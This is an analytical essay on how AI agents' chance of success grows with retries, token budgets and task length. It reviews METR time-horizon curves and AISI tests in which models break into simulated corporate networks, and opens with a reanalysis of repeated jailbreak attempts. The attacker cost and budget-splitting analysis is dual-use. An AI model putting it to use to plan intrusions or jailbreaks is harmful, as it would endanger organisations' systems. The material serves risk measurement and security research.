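The same pattern appears in attacks on the models themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed attempts to get harmful answers from several models by sending many variations of each of 159 requests. For most models, the average success rate rose slowly because a few requests hardly ever worked. It rose much faster for Llama 3 8B because every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts.

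Unequal difficulty also affects cost. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and works half the time against one server but once in a thousand times against another. An attacker who would take either server pays $2 on average by trying only the weak one, and an attacker who needs the strong one pays $1,000 on average. Using the average success rate of 25% gives about $4 a break-in, which is wrong for both attackers. A company that wants to know its own risk therefore needs the p of its own server rather than an industry average.

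An attacker who doesn't know p can learn about it from each failure. If every value between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely at first, the expected chance of success falls from 1/2 before the first attempt to 1/12 after ten failures. At some point it makes sense to move on to another target, even if the next attempt on this one would cost the same as the last.

### One long run or several short ones

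With a fixed number of tokens, an agent can make one long attempt or several short ones. The retry formula alone is not enough to determine which is better, because shortening an attempt also lowers its p.

McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs that split the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

| Task set | Total tokens per task | Solved with one long run | Solved with ten short runs |
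|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 |

On the fifth set, medical conversations scored against doctors' criteria, ten runs raised the share above a middling score from 0.501 to 0.784.

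The small gain on FrontierMath is a good measure of how far real attempts are from independent draws at one p. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens in a single run added 11.7 points, so a run of 1 million tokens solved roughly 51% of the problems. If every problem had that chance, ten such runs would solve 99.9%. They solved 65.3%, so the runs must mostly have failed on the same problems. (The set had only twelve, so the exact figures depend heavily on one or two of them.)

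Short runs also have to be long enough to make progress. Ten runs overtook one on Humanity's Last Exam once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. The budget had to reach between 5 and 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, and between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and all three models released since December 2025 did worse with ten runs than with one on FrontierMath. Future models may gain even less, though six models are too few to establish a trend.

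In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain why making a run longer differs from making more runs. They found that the number of tokens an agent uses before it succeeds at a given task varies little from run to run on a log scale. If each token had the same small chance of bringing success regardless of what came before, as the retry formula assumes, the slowest tenth of runs would need at least 22 times as many tokens as the fastest tenth.

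When the number of tokens a task needs varies little between runs, splitting the same total into short runs can greatly reduce the chance of success. Suppose half of runs succeed within 10 million tokens, and 90% succeed between 5 and 20 million. If the logarithm of the tokens needed follows a bell curve, one run of 20 million tokens succeeds 95% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten 2-million-token runs succeeds is less than 0.1%. If success were equally likely at every token, with the same median of 10 million, both plans would succeed 75% of the time.

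Jorgensen and colleagues describe success on a single task with an S-shaped curve based on a random walk, a process that moves forwards or backwards by chance. The server takeover behaves similarly when the agent retries each failed stage in place. It takes 40 steps on average, with a standard deviation of only about three, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over 32 stages. Five separate runs of eight steps would never succeed, because none could reach the end. If every failure instead sends the agent back to the start, the total number of steps varies far more, and extra steps work much like extra attempts.

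The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on a simulated corporate network. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete an attack on the network. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Three runs of 10 million tokens would have cost as much as one of 30 million and, on this evidence, would all have failed.

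An agent should also give up and start again at some point. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular divided the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes, for different limits on the length of an attempt. On difficult tasks, this cost per success fell and then rose as the limit increased. Very short attempts hardly ever succeed, while very long ones waste money after the agent has already made a fatal mistake. The best limit depends on the task, so a tester who fixes it in advance may make an attack look more expensive than it is.

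Liu, Mang and colleagues located this point in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) by comparing agents with plain repetition. Their tasks had scores instead of a pass mark, such as how tightly a program packs shapes into a space, and they rated the best result so far in Elo points, the system used for chess players. The gain from repetition on this scale can be calculated. If one group makes n independent attempts and another makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the best one comes from the first group are n to m. Ten times as many attempts therefore give odds of ten to one, which is a lead of 400 Elo points.

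Four coding agents with up to 100 million tokens each often improved faster than that at first and more slowly later. Early in a run, the agent's previous work helped it more than a fresh start would have. Later it helped less, typically after the agent had replaced its history with a summary several times to make room. On the packing task, Liu and colleagues used the point where a fresh start became more useful to divide 100 million tokens into three runs. The three runs beat one long run by 264 points, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short runs by 355 points.

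Refining one solution and making fresh attempts can also work together. On competitive programming problems, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy was about 0.49 when it used 160,000 tokens to refine its answer and 0.45 when it used them to write answers in parallel. The model reached about 0.61 when it did both, using millions of tokens.

An attacker can divide the budget in whichever way works best, so a tester who tries only one long run, or only ten short ones, will often measure less than F(b). Cutting off a long run afterwards also doesn't reliably show what a shorter run would have done. METR points out that the truncated run and the shorter run match only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how much budget it expects to have left, and under the best policy it often does.

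## How agents' success falls as tasks get longer

The retry formulas use p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. The accounts agent example used an invented value, but a company with a real agent has to estimate p for outcomes that nobody has tested. The best-known evidence comes from METR, which relates an agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person.

### How METR builds its time horizon

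Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time that humans typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours.) The agent then makes six separate runs at every task, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

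p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ).

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t = h, and β sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%, which is h / 4^(1/β). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length on the original tasks, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

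In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite of 228 tasks. On this suite, the 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4, 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval for Opus 4.5 of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

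In May, METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes over 30. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. A strong model fails so few of the tasks that there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%.

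In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, and finds models weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

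The trend is more reliable than the individual values. On the January suite, the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If the trend holds, in about 13 months the best models will have a 50% chance of completing a task eight times as long as today's 50% horizon.

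### A constant failure rate

METR chose the logistic curve because it is standard and fits reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why longer tasks are harder. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve that does. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

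p(t) = 2^(−t/h).

An agent's chance of success halves each time the task grows by one horizon length. In Ord's illustration, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would follow if a task were a chain of subtasks where failing any one meant failing the whole task, and the agent had little ability to recover from mistakes. The 32-step server takeover is such a chain when a failed step ends the attempt.

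If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be about a third of it, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise.

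A constant failure rate fit people less well. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that humans might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures might combine people of different ability.

### A failure rate that declines

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use for failures whose rate changes over time. It adds one number to Ord's formula, the shape parameter k:

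p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ).

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. At k = 0.6, for example, the rate ten hours into a task is 40% of the rate one hour in.

Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models, whereas Ord describes the same estimates as clustered around 0.6. Newer models had much lower failure rates overall, but k showed no trend across them.

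This led Ord to conclude, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026, that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. A better fit alone would have proved little, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but k was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A human-like k would explain this perfectly, yet its estimated k was much like the other models'.

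A falling curve of this sort doesn't prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. METR compares short tasks with long ones and doesn't track when a run goes wrong. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of 5 hours and the other half have a half-life of 20 hours. The agent then succeeds on 48% of 10-hour tasks and 3% of 80-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 48% success at 10 hours would imply only 0.3% at 80 hours.

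### What the curves imply far from the middle

Take an agent whose 50% horizon is exactly 10 hours. The logistic column uses METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling.

| | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% success on tasks up to | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 80% success on tasks up to | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 50% success on tasks up to | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
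| Success on an 80-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 14% |
| Task length at which one run in 1,000 succeeds | 100 hours | 460 hours | 29,000 hours |

At k = 0.9, the upper end of Hamilton's range, the Weibull model is much closer to the constant-rate model. It predicts 99% success on tasks of up to about 5 minutes and 1% success on the 80-hour task.

The gap between the Weibull and the logistic depends on the fitted slopes. The Weibull's 99% horizon is about a sixth of the logistic's in this table, but Ord puts it at a twentieth in Hamilton's results. Of the 14 language models that Hamilton compared, seven fitted the Weibull better and seven the logistic, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

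More testing could in principle tell the two curves apart where failures are very rare, but Hamilton estimates that this would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Similarly, METR publishes no 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

When weighting dangerous outcomes, the gap between the two models usually matters less on short tasks, where the agent is reliable. On a task that takes a person 5 minutes, the constant-rate model gives this agent a 99.4% chance of success and the Weibull model gives it 96.2%. A company worried about that outcome should assume the agent will succeed in either case. The difference matters when many separate tasks must all succeed. The chance that a hundred such tasks all succeed is 56% at the first figure and 2% at the second.

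When an outcome has a low chance of success, its weight can depend heavily on which curve is used. The 80-hour task is 23 times as likely to succeed under the Weibull curve as under the constant rate. The choice also matters for an attacker who can afford a thousand attempts, and so could expect to complete a task that succeeds once in a thousand tries. Such a task is 100 hours long on one curve, but on the logistic curve it is nearly fifteen years of full-time human work. The second figure isn't credible, because it extrapolates the curve to almost a thousand times the length of the longest task in the suite. A weighting that used the logistic formula without a cut-off would still include it.

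### How well the middle is known

Even the 50% figure depends on the chosen curve, especially for strong models. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, then refitted the logistic curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on trivial tasks, so a few real failures make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks gave all models the same slope.

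The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that four in five of its guesses at a task's length are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest time estimates are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%. But METR's averages leave out people who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, so the two corrections partly cancel.

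Task length also predicts difficulty better in some ranges than in others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's 228 tasks and 26 models to fit the relation between human time and difficulty without assuming a straight line. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An outcome that takes a person 25 minutes deserves nearly the same weight as one that takes 5 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relation is a straight line for tasks longer than those METR has tried, and another range where difficulty barely rises would put many more outcomes within reach at once.

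### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, even though 80% is close enough to the middle of the success range that they ought to be reliable. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent passes 70% of one-hour tasks almost every time and never passes the other 30%. It will almost always pass a typical one-hour task, but its chance of passing one picked at random is below 70%. Moss thought that METR was measuring the first probability and that users need the second. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's model gave an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on randomly picked ones, compared with METR's 15 minutes.

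Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the logistic curve is fitted to every run on every task, so the hard tasks already lower it. Moss accepted that METR's method does not measure typical tasks, but did not accept that it properly measures randomly picked ones. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, agreed that the question should be about a random task, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that many human times are guesses, and Moss's model counts errors in those guesses as real differences in difficulty, which makes success look less predictable than it is.

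METR put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 42 minutes and Moss put it at about 5, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. Later checks mostly support the critics who think METR's estimate is too short, since alternative curves and corrections for noise tend to lengthen the 80% horizon. On the benchmark itself, 42 minutes is therefore more likely to be too short than ten times too long.

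Moss's underlying point about mixed difficulty is sound, and it limits how well these percentages apply to a single outcome. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs at the fitted success rates. If the accounts agent has a 50% chance of success on 10-hour tasks and a server takeover is a 10-hour task, the agent may well succeed at the takeover every time or never.

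### Other kinds of work

METR's main suite consists mostly of software, machine learning and security tasks that a program can score. In July 2025, METR applied a rougher version of the method to existing tests in other fields. On scientific questions, mathematics contests and programming, AI models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every 2 to 6 months. Their horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. An earlier analysis of one of those screen-based tests traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

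These levels are old, but they differ enough that using one curve for every outcome on a list is risky. An agent that moves money through a payment tool may have a very different chance of success from one that has to click through a bank's website, even though a person would take about as long either way.

In some fields, length has little effect on success. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these results gives a 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes, which METR regards as a sign that the measure doesn't suit the task. A job's price is also a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the expensive ones.

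OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed actual research tasks at the company without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, turning October's 46% into 21%. The measured 35% is much higher, which is consistent with a declining failure rate or a mix of easy and hard tasks. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may reflect changes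 in which tasks researchers hand over.

Naam argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes inside Google and, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Some of this gap arises because METR times capable people who are new to the problem. Naam notes that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster, so the same work counts as a much shorter task inside a company. An intruder in an unfamiliar network is also new to the problem and can often check whether a step has worked, so METR's figures are probably a better guide to break-ins than to a researcher's daily work.

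## How agents' success rises with spending

METR set token limits for its original time horizons high enough for agents' success rates to level off. But on hard tasks, recent agents often keep improving up to the largest budget anyone has tried, so their chance of success is better described as a curve over spending than as a single rate. Like any measured success rate, this curve is only a lower bound on F(b).

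### Three numbers from one curve

In its July 2026 review of capability metrics, METR writes s(x) for the score that an agent or a person achieves by spending x. The score can be the chance of success on one task, and the spending can be in dollars, tokens or hours. The figures below are invented and describe one break-in.

| Spending | Agent's chance of success | Human expert's chance of success |
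|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | 0% |
| $100 | 50% | 5% |
| $1,000 | 65% | 65% |
| $5,000 | 70% | 95% |

*Score at fixed spending* is the agent's score, s(x), at a chosen level of spending, x. For example, the agent scores 50% at $100. Most published test results are scores at fixed spending.

*Spending at fixed score* is the smallest spending x at which the curve reaches a chosen score. The agent needs $1,000 to reach 65%. If its curve levels off at 70%, it never reaches 90%, so its spending at that score is infinite.

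The *expenditure horizon* is the largest amount at which the agent does at least as well as a person who spends the same. Here it is $1,000, provided that the person stays ahead at every higher amount. An attacker with less than that would do better to use the agent, and one with more would do better to hire the expert. METR draws the curves crossing this way because agents tend to do better at low spending and people at high spending. If the agent is better at every level of spending, there is no finite expenditure horizon. If the two curves have similar slopes where they cross, a small error in either one can move the horizon a long way.

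Spending at fixed score is usually the most useful of the three for weighting a dangerous outcome, since it gives the budget at which F(b) reaches a chosen level, such as one half. A score at fixed spending depends on a budget that the tester may have picked for reasons unrelated to attackers. For example, AISI used to stop its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens. METR notes that without this cap, AISI could not calculate a time horizon because the models passed too many tasks.

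### What larger budgets add

AISI has since measured the curve over a much wider range. Its narrow cyber tasks are self-contained security puzzles that an agent solves by finding a hidden string. According to McFadyen and colleagues, who reanalysed the results, AISI tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. The agents learned whether they had solved a task but got no credit for partial progress. The curve shows the share of runs that had succeeded by a given number of tokens.

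AISI reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. The suite has 70 to 80 tasks, depending on the analysis, so 8% is about six tasks. These are likely to be among the hardest in the suite, and a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded that no model could solve them. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens.

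Larger token budgets greatly lengthen time horizons. At the frontier, AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon on these tasks rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. For another recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

A low cap also makes progress from one model to the next look slower. AISI had estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month trend were also 60% steeper, horizons would double about every 2.9 months.

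One reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI plotted the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each task against the time a skilled person would take, for 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The result was a power law:

tokens needed ≈ C × (human time)ᵃ, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure on one of them may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens. (AISI also gives some round figures: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise much faster than the fitted exponent allows, since an exponent of 1 would make the hour only 60 times as expensive as the minute. They are best read as loose orders of magnitude.)

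Agents must also fail on long tasks for reasons that more tokens only partly fix, such as mistakes they never notice. If running out of tokens were the only cause, a budget 20 times as large would cover tasks at least 20 times as long, because the exponent is no higher than 1. The frontier horizon grew only sevenfold.

AISI found a similar pattern in attacks on whole networks. Attacking its simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, The Last Ones, requires a chain of 32 steps. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau. The person running the agent needed no technical skill to get this gain. Newer models also got further with the same number of tokens. With 10 million, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

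Which part of the curve matters depends on the attacker. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that results at high budgets indicate what well-resourced groups could do, while results at low budgets indicate how many people could misuse a model. A company that has nothing a well-funded group would want can reasonably give more weight to the low-budget results.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves tasks that earlier models couldn't, because it succeeds more often, or because it uses fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these on six sets of tasks:

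- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five runs.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens that the model needs to solve those tasks.

The average cost of a success is c/p, where c is the cost of an attempt and p is the probability that it succeeds. Better efficiency lowers c, and better reliability raises p. Extending the agent's reach matters most, since it can make a practically infinite cost affordable.

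Newer models had greater reach on all six sets and were more reliable on all but HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations. Efficiency improved on four sets, with no clear change on the hardest mathematics or on Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress has come mainly from reach and reliability. The results were much the same when the comparison included only tasks within every model's reach. This suggests that newer models' attempts at harder tasks, which need more tokens, do not hide much of a gain in efficiency.

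The cyber tasks fit the general conclusion less well, because they had the largest efficiency gain of the six sets as well as a large gain in reach. Falling token use therefore probably accounts for more of the progress on break-ins than on mathematics. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so replacing an agent's model with a newer one can make a particular outcome less likely.

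Requiring two successes in five runs keeps a single lucky run from counting as an ability. That makes sense for tracking progress but is too strict for measuring danger. If an attack works in 10% of runs, the chance of at least two successes in five is only 8%, so this test would usually place the attack outside the model's reach. Yet an attacker who can keep trying needs ten runs on average to succeed once, which may cost very little. At the other extreme, the plain reachable set includes every outcome with a probability above zero. A useful definition for security lies between the two and should depend on how many attempts the attacker can afford and can make before being stopped.

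The same rule limits measured reliability. A task counts as within reach only if the agent succeeds in at least two of five attempts, so its measured success rate can't be below 40%. Attacks that work once in a hundred tries can still be worth paying for, but they hardly appear in any of the three measures.

### Where more money buys little

HealthBench is the clearest case of extra tokens making almost no difference. Increasing the budget from the usual 16,000 tokens to 10 million, more than 600 times as many, raised the average score by 0.3 points. All six models' scores had levelled off within the usual budget.

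Repeated answers did help on HealthBench. The share of runs with an answer above a middling score rose by 14 percentage points between the first submission and the best one, and 90% of that gain came within three submissions, at little cost. The gain depends partly on counting each run's best answer, since the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

AISI's explanation is that spending helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious about HealthBench, where they say the plateau may reflect missing knowledge, a grader that can't distinguish good answers from better ones, or software poorly suited to the task.

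If AISI's explanation is right, extra tokens should help the accounts agent much more with taking over a server, where it can test each step, than with wording one message that asks a clerk to approve a false invoice.

Some curves are flat because testers already use large budgets. On the programming tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points. On TerminalBench's command-line tasks, raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points. Yet AISI reports gains of about 25% on these two sets between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The curves rise steeply at first and then flatten, so the gain from extra spending depends on the starting budget.

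A curve can also flatten either because a model has reached the limit of its ability or because little of the task is left. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that both the oldest and the newest of five models levelled off before 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

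### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, AISI published a test that measured probability, time and cost together. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder successor to The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network with a deliberate way in. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route for the models to find. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the target company's research systems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it.

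| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The table omits GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, which ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

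GPT-6 Astra could achieve more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a capable model. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had come close to completing all of The Last Ones in earlier tests. GPT-6.2 Astra was more efficient than GPT-6 Astra, with cost down 61% and time down 64%. Both Astra models succeeded every time, so their results could not show whether reliability had also improved.

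Since all twelve runs succeeded, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate under the test's conditions is at least 78%, though not necessarily 100%. The median run cost $168, so a budget of $168 would have been too small for about half of the runs. The estimate of F(b) is therefore near one half at $168 and close to 1 at the cost of the most expensive run.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI builds into the public versions. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system watched for the intrusion or responded to it. One standard Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and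 GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The result is better evidence of what a model can do once it has some access to a network than of whether it can break in from outside.

However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh also says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and is not evidence that it could evade a capable security team. But he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves.

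The lack of defenders matters most for the weights, because without them a failed step rarely ended the attack. Suppose a security team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. A 42.6-hour run would then go undetected 11% of the time, and a 15.4-hour run 45% of the time. An attacker willing to pay $168 for a company's research systems would usually also pay $429, so against a defended network, saving 27 hours is probably worth far more than saving $261.

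### How long a high price protects

A cost barrier, the gap between what an outcome costs and what an attacker would spend on it, can disappear quickly. In April 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, Bowley (2026) calculated in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. Eight months later, AISI reported a median cost of $168 for a harder attack. That is equivalent to paying an expert $8.40 an hour for the 20 hours they would need to complete The Last Ones.

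Part of the change comes from falling prices for the same level of ability. The Decoder reports that AISI found a 100-million-token test on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that performs about as well as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. Open models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on this test. If the price fell from $85 to $46 in those seven months, it was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a $10,000 attack would cost $1,000 in a little over two years. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, so this estimate only gives a sense of scale.

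Token prices can mislead when models differ in ability. The same 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, about a seventieth of Opus's price. By the c/p formula, DeepSeek is cheaper for breaking in only if its chance of success is more than a seventieth of Opus's.

Users can also run open models without a provider's safeguards or monitoring, which removes a barrier other than price. Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to the two Astra models during 2027, based on AISI's estimate of a four-to-six-month lag. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

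Even so, developers and testers keep spending more on the hardest tasks. METR quotes Gundlach and colleagues, who found that a fixed level of capability gets dramatically cheaper over time, while frontier performance requires ever higher spending. Spending could be rising because agents now do larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or because agents spend more on the same task, so that their cost rises as a fraction of the human cost. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that people often confuse these two explanations.

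Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. If an agent does a 2-hour task for $10 and a 20-hour task for $100, it costs 5% as much as the person on each. The ratio can stay at 5% for much longer tasks. If the agent instead spends $150 rather than $10 to raise its success rate on the 2-hour task, its cost rises from 5% to 75% of the person's. Such improvements soon stop being worth the money to an ordinary employer, but a criminal who can't find a willing expert may keep paying for them.

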